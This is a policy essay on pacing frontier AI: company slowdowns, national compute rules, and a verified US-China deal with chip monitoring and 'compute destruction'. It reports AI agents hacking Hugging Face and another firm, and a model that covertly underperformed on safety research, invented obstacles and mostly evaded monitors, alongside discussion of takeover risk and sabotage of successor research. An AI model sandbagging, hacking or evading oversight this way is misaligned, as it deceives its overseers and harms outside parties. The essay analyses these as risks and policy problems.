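A company can slow its own AI development without anyone else's agreement, and a government can slow its domestic AI industry without a treaty. *AI 2040* describes a plan for each. In Plan C, a leading company uses part of its lead to improve safety. It trains new models more slowly or pauses training, and moves staff and chips to alignment and security. In Plan C+, a national government slows every AI company in the country, so that none of them falls behind a domestic competitor by slowing down.

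Plan C gains little time, because the next company is probably American and only a few months behind the leader. Plan C+ should last longer, but it needs a government willing to act.

### How far a six-month lead stretches

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps going at its usual pace. If the leader stops all capability research, the rival draws level in six months. If the leader only slows down, to a fraction v of its usual pace, the gap shrinks by 1 − v months every month, and the rival draws level after

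6 ÷ (1 − v) months.

The leader's new pace depends on how much compute it gives up. Larsen's best guess was that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the compute. If the same relation holds for smaller cuts, a leader that moves a share s of its research compute to safety progresses at v = (1 − s)^0.78 times its original pace. The last column of the table measures safety work in months of the company's entire research compute.

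| Research compute moved to safety | Leader's pace | Rival catches up after | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% of normal | 76 months | 7.6 |
| 50% | 58% of normal | 14 months | 7.2 |
| 90% | 17% of normal | 7 months | 6.5 |
| 100% | Stopped | 6 months | 6.0 |

On these assumptions, a six-month lead allows six to eight months of safety work, however the company spreads it out. The company's choice mainly affects which models its researchers study. If it stops completely, they study the models they already have. If it moves only a tenth of its compute to safety work, they can study a long series of stronger and more dangerous models, but this depends on a rival taking six years to close a six-month gap, which the company can't count on.

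Given Larsen's range of uncertainty, the catch-up time in the 50% row could be 13 to 19 months. A careful company would also end its slowdown before the rival caught up. To keep a two-month lead, it could slow down for just under ten months instead of 14.

A six-month lead may also be too generous an assumption. Amodei says the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. With a two-month lead, moving half the compute gives the leader less than five months. A lead also shrinks when the whole field speeds up. If the leader gained its six months at last year's pace, and the rival now works twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the rival can do the same work in three months.

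### What companies did in 2026

The push to slow down followed a security failure. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to harden itself.

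A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had over 1,200 signatures within about a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's response was just as conditional. The company said it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

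By September Amodei thought that point had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a collective, sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

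Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them to understand dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models extremely useful for alignment research, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

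No single company's lead is long enough to provide a year or two, so his plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

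Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and Washington called the essay a hoax. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed that an unrestrained race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he objected to the essay coming from Anthropic, which was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't want the industry to police itself.

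On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for four levels of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. A company could comply with every control Basu describes and still race to build more advanced AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only a start.

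Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it from the first day. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more were following.

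This is Plan C on a very small scale. Amodei himself recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

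The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will need six more generations of its Claude models once AI starts improving itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Häggström seems right that two weeks will not change the outcome, though a company with a procedure for a two-week wait can adopt a longer one more easily than a company with no procedure.

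### What stops companies from going further

Two companies in a race may both prefer slowing down together to racing. But each may do better by racing whatever the other does, because it gains a lead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions don't remove it, since a company that wants AI to go well has reason to fear losing to one that doesn't care.

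Companies can slow down together more easily if they do it in repeated small steps. The AI Futures Project suggests that once every company trusts the same outside risk assessments, each could take a small step and wait to see whether the others matched it. A company that cheated would lose the others' cooperation in the next round. Embedded evaluators could make cheating visible, which is why Amodei puts them first. The project admits that the arrangement would be fragile, because one defector could send everyone back to racing. It also depends on there being more rounds, and a company that thinks it is a few months from superintelligence has little reason to care about cooperation next year.

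Investors add to the pressure, but it is hard to tell how much. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the delay. They rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives little sign that shareholders strongly opposed the delay. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would postpone its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, the company was still reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

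Antitrust law is a more specific obstacle. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products can look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety. A company may decide alone to release less or train more slowly, but it takes on legal risk if it coordinates that decision with its rivals or appears to.

In his essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Six days after he published it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need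 not wait for one.

The suit may well fail, since several executives praising an essay falls well short of a contract. But it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that a joint pause would require. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety data companies may exchange, but it probably couldn't protect an agreement to stop training, which a longer version of Plan C needs.

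There are two ways to limit AI companies without an agreement between them. First, each company can adopt a limit on its own and hope that the others do the same. Kaplan describes Pachocki's common limits as something the companies could use individually. Second, a government can impose the limit by law, which is Plan C+.

### What the law requires now

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can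 cost up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws limits how capable a model can be. A developer could accurately describe a reckless plan, report each incident on time and train a stronger model without breaking them. The laws would still help a government that wanted to slow companies down, because it would already have a list of covered developers and some practice in auditing them. But an annual audit is too slow if a company trains several models in a year.

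Amodei wants a federal law that does grant such a power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, not only when they release it. They would also have to submit to testing and accept embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit the use of new models to build better ones, and capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up. In Parekh's summary, the government or licensed testers could stop internal training as well as a release. Amodei would let states set stricter rules in most areas. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

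Federal officials had shown little interest in regulating AI companies. When the White House unveiled its industry accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### Four ways to slow a whole industry

The AI Futures Project spent most of a week in August drafting rules for Plan C+, and presented them as tentative. There are four options, from easiest to most demanding.

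The first is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use 100% of their compute to serve outside customers, so auditors would only need to check that no chips were being used for anything else. Companies would keep most of their income. They could still stockpile training data before the pause began, and their human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

The second divides up the compute. At least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most work mixes the two. The project therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used those chips to improve its models would then be paying for work that benefits its competitors.

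This is clever, but it could also make the safety research less relevant, because a company that has to publish everything may keep its best models and code out of the experiments. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, let outside auditors approve redactions, and raise the share once the system worked.

As a rough illustration, suppose companies now spend half their compute on capability research. Cutting this to 5% is a tenfold reduction, which by Larsen's guess makes progress six times slower. The project also assumes that safety research would produce enough ideas useful for capabilities to be worth another 5%. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10%, a fivefold reduction, and progress would be about 3.5 times slower. A year under this rule would bring about as much progress as three and a half months without it.

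The third option is to allow only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier to help with AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait works on the same principle but is nearly twenty times shorter. The rule is most restrictive if AI is improving itself quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then much less capable than a new one. If progress is slow, the older model is almost as good and the rule restricts research little, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen should find it easy to accept. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to judge whether a given use of AI counts as AI research, and the more exceptions the rule makes for safety work, the easier it is to abuse.

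The fourth option limits risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. The project prefers this option in principle because it rewards companies for using safer but less efficient designs and lets them speed up when they can show that doing so is safe.

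Its example is alarming. The assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months from automated coding to top-expert AI, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce that to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the project converts this to a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. The figures do fit together over 18 months:

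1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But a slowdown is meant to lengthen the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted three years at the same monthly limit, the total risk would be about 66%, most of the way back to the full-speed figure. The monthly limit has to fall as the takeoff gets longer, or the regulation will permit nearly as much risk as it was meant to prevent.

Assessors would also need to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance for an event that has never happened, and METR's published reviews give no such numbers. Companies would press assessors to be lenient, and a government could use a rule that depends on judgement to punish a company it disliked. That is harder with a compute share that applies to everyone. A first law based on a percentage of compute or the age of a model looks much safer, because officials can check either one and correct the rule if it turns out badly.

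The compute rule would need better data than the public has. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published its own figures as a start.

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should begin at around the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing today would be clearly good or roughly neutral, but all of them would start a moderate pilot now. Waiting is risky because AI may have passed a more dangerous milestone by the time everyone agrees that it has reached this one.

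The usual objection to slowing down alone is that China would catch up. *America First* argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and considers whether the United States could therefore set the pace alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that it could for about a year. The project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might obtain whatever they race to build soon afterward. A country that slowed down and used the time to improve security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered. Noahpinion is more cautious about slowing down, and would restrict only work that could do serious and irreversible harm.

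### Choosing what to measure

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. In November, Pachocki proposed a measure based on pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. (Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way.) He published OpenAI's own scores, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing so even though this hurt the company by letting competitors see where it stands.

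In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This matters for anyone setting a limit, because companies would reach one set 0.05 below the current best in about four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

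Kaplan points out that loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep making its models more capable. Losses are hard to compare across companies too, since OpenAI measured its scores on text from its own private code.

Companies could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would assign very low probability to ordinary text containing that letter, so its score would look poor. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, but they think other proposals are better and would use it only as part of a larger set of rules. The same caution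 seems right for any single metric, because companies will optimise whatever the law measures.

### What a few months can produce

A short delay can clearly help security. Amodei says that Anthropic used its delay to put more people on security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these may have been trivial, but a company can count such issues, fix them and check that they are gone.

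Alignment is harder to speed up in this way. Plan C's chances depend largely on AI doing most of the research, since a few hundred people won't get far in six months. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few months are enough, but a result from November makes that look less likely.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that were working and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

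If every safety task were affected equally, the company in the 50% row of the table would get about four and a half months of useful work instead of seven. It could make up for that with more compute if it knew about the problem. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A company in a hurry might try a promising alignment method, see its AI researchers fail, and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

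The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it doesn't show that the model was scheming to protect itself. Some of the tasks looked questionable, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. Companies might reduce the problem by making it easier for models to refuse and by better explaining the purpose of the research.

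Still, OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so another company's next model could develop a similar one. That company's staff would have to check for it before trusting the model with alignment research. They would need to run matched tasks, read the transcripts, and perhaps retrain and test again. Fourteen days seems short for that, but six months might be enough for one model if the company doesn't replace it with a stronger one in the meantime.

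## A verified international slowdown

The United States can slow its own AI companies for only a limited time before China catches up. A longer slowdown requires China to slow down too, and neither government would take the other's word that it had. In a verified slowdown, both countries agree to develop AI more slowly, and each can check whether the other is doing so.

The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, the deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. According to Larsen, nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. The detail also makes Plan A unusually easy to criticize, and its most serious critic uses the project's own numbers to argue against it.

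### What happens in the story

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, although it has not yet fully automated even coding. The US government wants to slow down, but analysts insist that China would pull ahead. So in 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the story assumes the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart America when it would benefit from doing so.

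In the project's shorter stories about Plans B, C and D, talks fail because Washington won't let China check American compliance. Kokotajlo, who described these stories to 80,000 Hours, thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

Plan A starts with both countries declaring their AI chips and pausing all new training runs for about six months. Each country refits its existing data centres so that they can serve customers but can't do large training runs, and starts building new training centres that the other can monitor. Training then resumes under a capability limit, which both countries raise at the same time and rate.

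Other countries join later, in what the scenario calls the Consortium. They accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Each government still regulates its own companies. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials from both countries planned together constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project.

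AI reaches top-expert level in the mid-2030s instead of 2030, and the countries pause development again at that level. AIs at this level can do almost any job, but the project thinks people could still control them even if their goals were somewhat wrong. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, the outgoing cables are too slow to carry a stolen model, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious. Billions of top-expert AIs then work on alignment. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

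In the story they succeed. Around 2040, governments give the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons to AIs they consider fully aligned, while people keep running everyday policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows. Alexander says this timing is only for narrative flow, and that if the AIs want until 2100 to be sure of their methods, people should give them that time.

The plan rests on four principles: buying time, research transparency, broad diffusion and reversibility. To buy time, governments ban rapid intelligence explosions. For transparency, companies publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Diffusion means that companies in many countries reach the frontier, so nobody controls the only powerful AI. Slower progress and open research largely bring this about, because companies that are behind can read the leaders' methods and have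 time to catch up.

Under the plan, a slow decade leaves the world with far more chips, so if the deal collapsed, the new race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Reversibility addresses this danger by allowing each side to destroy the other's new data centres.

The deal is a recommendation and its effects are predictions, but some details mix the two. The project recommends a "citizens' dividend", which pays people out of the proceeds of AI, and wants foreigners to receive it too. In the story foreigners get less than Americans because the project expects that outcome, though Kokotajlo would like equal payments in the long run. He has also changed his mind about the opening, and would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same.

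### Finding the chips

Inspectors must verify that the declared chips are used only as the deal allows and that no undeclared chips exist. Plan A begins by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments tell these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they do.

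The next step is to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as power plants produce. The two countries could trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

The countries then have to make sure that the chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two methods. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. This could start immediately, but each country would have to let foreigners into its most sensitive buildings. Alternatively, countries could verify the chips' location remotely, which is less intrusive but requires a mechanism that both sides trust.

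Smuggling makes the count harder. Kokotajlo points out that a deal depends much more on whether Beijing knows where the smuggled chips in China are than on whether Washington does. If Chinese companies have hidden chips from their own government as well, Beijing can't prove that it is complying even if it wants to. He would therefore either properly enforce American export controls or repeal them.

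### Monitoring what the chips do

Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can inspect. The auditors check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

Much of this equipment still has to be built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its conclusions about some other AI activities are less certain. In one of its schemes, governments install simple verification devices in data centres and set up a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to analyse confidential records without revealing them.

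In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot of a "recomputation" system on one rack of Nvidia chips. Taps on the network cables record data passing to and from the chips, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the work to check that the results match. Verifying a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, whose owner may be trying to cheat, would be much harder.

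Kokotajlo expects the first round of hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add roughly 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the equipment isn't ready when the deal begins, inspectors can touch the chips to confirm that they are cold and switched off. That would work today, but customers couldn't use the chips. He thinks a crash programme could have the new system running in six to 18 months, and Alexander estimates that the technology is one to two years away. The story's six-month pause is at the fast end of these estimates, so it depends on governments doing some of the work beforehand.

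A simple limit on compute would be easier to monitor. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse measures, such as the total compute used to train a model or the share of chips used for training, reveal too little to catch covert development. A company could stay well under the compute limit while testing a method that the deal forbids.

Under Plan A, AI companies would publish nearly everything. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains how radical this is. Roughly, anyone could see whatever a company's AI researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo disagreed, because a company audited once a month can do as it likes between visits. It could also pass off dangerous work as alignment research, and a government auditor might miss the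 deception, while a rival company would notice it.

Kokotajlo thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. As an alternative, he suggests that auditors bring a device, which nobody has built yet, containing their own AIs. These AIs would search a company's records, report only whether the company had broken the rules, and then be deleted.

### The missing 1.5%

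Chips hidden from inspectors are the hardest to monitor. The AI Futures Project imagines the Chinese Communist Party hiding smuggled chips in a secret data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station. It calculates that a project with 1.5% of China's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Larsen's estimate that an explosion takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute allows a rough check. Suppose an explosion would take one year for a company that uses a tenth of the world's AI compute for research. Before the deal, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI compute and China 8%, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If each country hid 1.5% of its chips, China would have 0.12% of the world's compute hidden and the United States 1.2%.

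| Covert project | Share of world compute | Time to an explosion | Range from Larsen's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.12% | 31 years | 11 to 54 years |
| American | 1.2% | 5 years | 3 to 7 years |

The project's claim about China looks plausible on these assumptions. But the same rate of cheating is much more dangerous when Americans do it, so China has good reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States would. All of these times would also shrink as algorithms improved, and Plan A calls for publishing the improvements, which covert projects could then copy.

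Kokotajlo responds to worries about covert projects by arguing that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in a few months, so anyone afraid of the hidden project should be even more afraid of the current race. This is a good argument against racing, but it is less reassuring to a government that has already slowed its companies down, because a covert project would then be the only one moving at full speed. Plan A addresses this by keeping the open projects moving fast enough to stay ahead, which Kokotajlo counts as an advantage over a halt.

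### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Suppose the monitoring works, and everyone can see that a Chinese company is developing AIs that learn continually on the job. The method makes them much more capable but breaks many of the techniques that keep them aligned. The US government wants the development stopped, but the Chinese regulator thinks it is fine.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but objects that Plan A is only half a deal. It argues that the plan explains at length how governments would see and could destroy each other's computing, but has no real procedure for deciding what to allow.

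In Kokotajlo's account, the two governments would argue and bargain over the Chinese method. Washington might threaten tariffs or leave China out of the next Olympics. The more frightening a project was, the more pressure other countries would apply. He hopes the process would become more formal over time and rely more on technical experts.

That is probably how governments would behave, with or without a written procedure. But it protects people only from dangers that some powerful government recognises. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe to be safe, probably in the first few years, while they are still learning. Publishing the research lets outside scientists and competing companies point out the mistake, but regulators could still ignore them.

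### Mutually assured compute destruction

If bargaining fails, the last resort in Plan A is for each country to destroy the other's new data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction and proposes using two methods to carry it out.

The technical method is a kill switch. New American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. Either country could shut down the other's chips without hurting anyone by stopping its messages. But an engineer might find a way around the switch, and politicians may not trust a safeguard they can't understand.

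The cruder method is for each side to build its new data centres where the other can easily seize them. The United States puts its centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China puts its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, each side can send troops to seize the other's centres, and the owners will presumably wreck the chips first to prevent their capture. Either way, the chips are destroyed. Without this arrangement, China would have to fire missiles at sites such as those in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which could easily start a world war.

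Destroying the new sites would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Doing so is meant to be very expensive, so that a government might go through with it if it expected to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence, but would not threaten it over a trade dispute.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Host countries would bargain over their sovereignty. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others in the chip supply chain would do the same, and could demand exemptions, technology or security guarantees. Kokotajlo's partial answer is that the two powers could ask another country if Canada refused, and that a country like Mongolia, with no AI industry of its own, might be glad to gain a say in how AI develops. The two powers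 could well find a host this way, but each new participant would also want a say over when to destroy the chips, and Kokotajlo admits that disagreements over this could make the negotiations fail.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The deal holds back new algorithms, but companies keep adding chips. If someone breaks the deal, an intelligence explosion could use all of those chips.

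His calculation starts with the project's forecasts. The world's stock of AI compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes it 10^2.1, or roughly 100, times larger. It grows at the same rate for one more year and then by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for six years, which multiplies it by nearly 100 again. By 2040 the stock is about 10,000 times what it was in 2030.

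Davidson takes each tenfold increase to make an explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two such steps and a ten-thousandfold increase is four:

5² = 25 and 5⁴ = 625

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These durations depend heavily on the factor of five, so the table also shows results for Larsen's best guess of six and for both ends of Larsen's range.

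| Speed-up per tenfold compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally. Many steps in a training run have to happen in order, so ten thousand times as many chips would not finish it ten thousand times sooner. But even an intelligence explosion that took a month would leave inspectors and politicians very little time to react.

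Banned algorithms make the problem worse. Companies in Plan A can invent new algorithms but have to publish them, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could immediately use all the banned ones. Each year, more companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

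How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race that Plan A replaces would be. If a race were 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk of extinction were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, the many chips built under the deal might cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

Kokotajlo's main reply is that a collapse in the 2030s would come after years of published research, so people would know much more about alignment than they do now. Extra chips could also make safer designs practical. If an AI that reasons in readable English needed ten times as much compute as one that didn't, a country whose stock of chips was growing quickly could have enough within a year or two. He still calls Davidson's concerns very reasonable, and would be happy with a version of Plan A that banned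 new data centres and let algorithms improve instead.

### Would a government go through with it?

The extra chips would be much less dangerous if governments reliably destroyed them whenever the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that they would, for three reasons.

The other parties might not notice a violation in time. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a few days spent confirming the violation could be too long. The violator might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for gaps in the monitoring.

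They might also fail to destroy the chips fast enough. The cheating country could disable the kill switches beforehand and fly in troops to defend its data centres. A third power would make the task harder still. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres near the United States and others near China, neither country could destroy them all alone. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them, and China might prefer to side with Europe.

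Davidson worries most that countries would decide against destroying a cheater's data centres. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks. Under compute destruction, the country enforcing the deal would have to strike first, so the same fear would deter it too. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or hold back and keep its economy running.

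The rival would also have to destroy the cheating country's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise soon rebuild the data centres. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to special zones within the rival's reach. By the late 2030s in the plan's scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, so destroying the zones would destroy most of the economy. The threat to destroy them becomes less believable every year, while the growing stock of chips makes it more important.

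Kokotajlo accepts that governments might lack the resolve to enforce a slowdown. He imagines American companies announcing, after real progress in alignment, that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries aren't convinced, but they think it will probably be all right and don't want to wreck their economies over a small risk, so they let the United States go ahead. He still thinks this is much better than the present race, because people would have had several years to study the danger, and other countries would only stand aside if the remaining risk looked fairly small.

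That holds if governments judge the risk correctly, but Kokotajlo's greatest fear is that regulators will be mistaken. A government that wrongly believes the new AI is safe has no reason to destroy anything, so the deterrent does not protect against the failure he considers most likely.

Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grew, countries could programme highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove human hesitation. But a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's industry before anyone had checked it. Governments would also have to hand that decision to AIs while still trying to find out whether AIs could be trusted.

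### What China would gain

Plan A narrows the American lead in both chips and algorithms. In the story, the United States' share of the world's AI compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China can also read every published algorithm.

The change in shares affects Davidson's calculation. By the time total compute has grown 10,000-fold, the American stock has grown about 4,400-fold and the Chinese stock 25,000-fold. At a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, an explosion would run about 350 times faster than before the deal on American chips and about 1,200 times faster on Chinese chips. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a far better position to win the race than it is now.

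If both countries destroyed their new data centres, they would fall back on older chips, and the United States would again have ten times as many as China. China would therefore lose more than the United States by enforcing the deal, which gives it another reason to hesitate. China would keep its new knowledge of algorithms and probably of chip-making.

Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, but thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of that outcome. Kokotajlo adds that the United States stays ahead in compute throughout the story, and that Chinese intelligence has probably stolen most American algorithms already. If so, publishing them gives away little at first, but it would give away more if American companies learned to protect their secrets, as the government is urging them to.

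### How fast would the economy grow?

In Plan A, the American economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s despite the AI slowdown. Governments then limit growth to about one doubling a year because they fear its effects. In the AI Futures Project's model, world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

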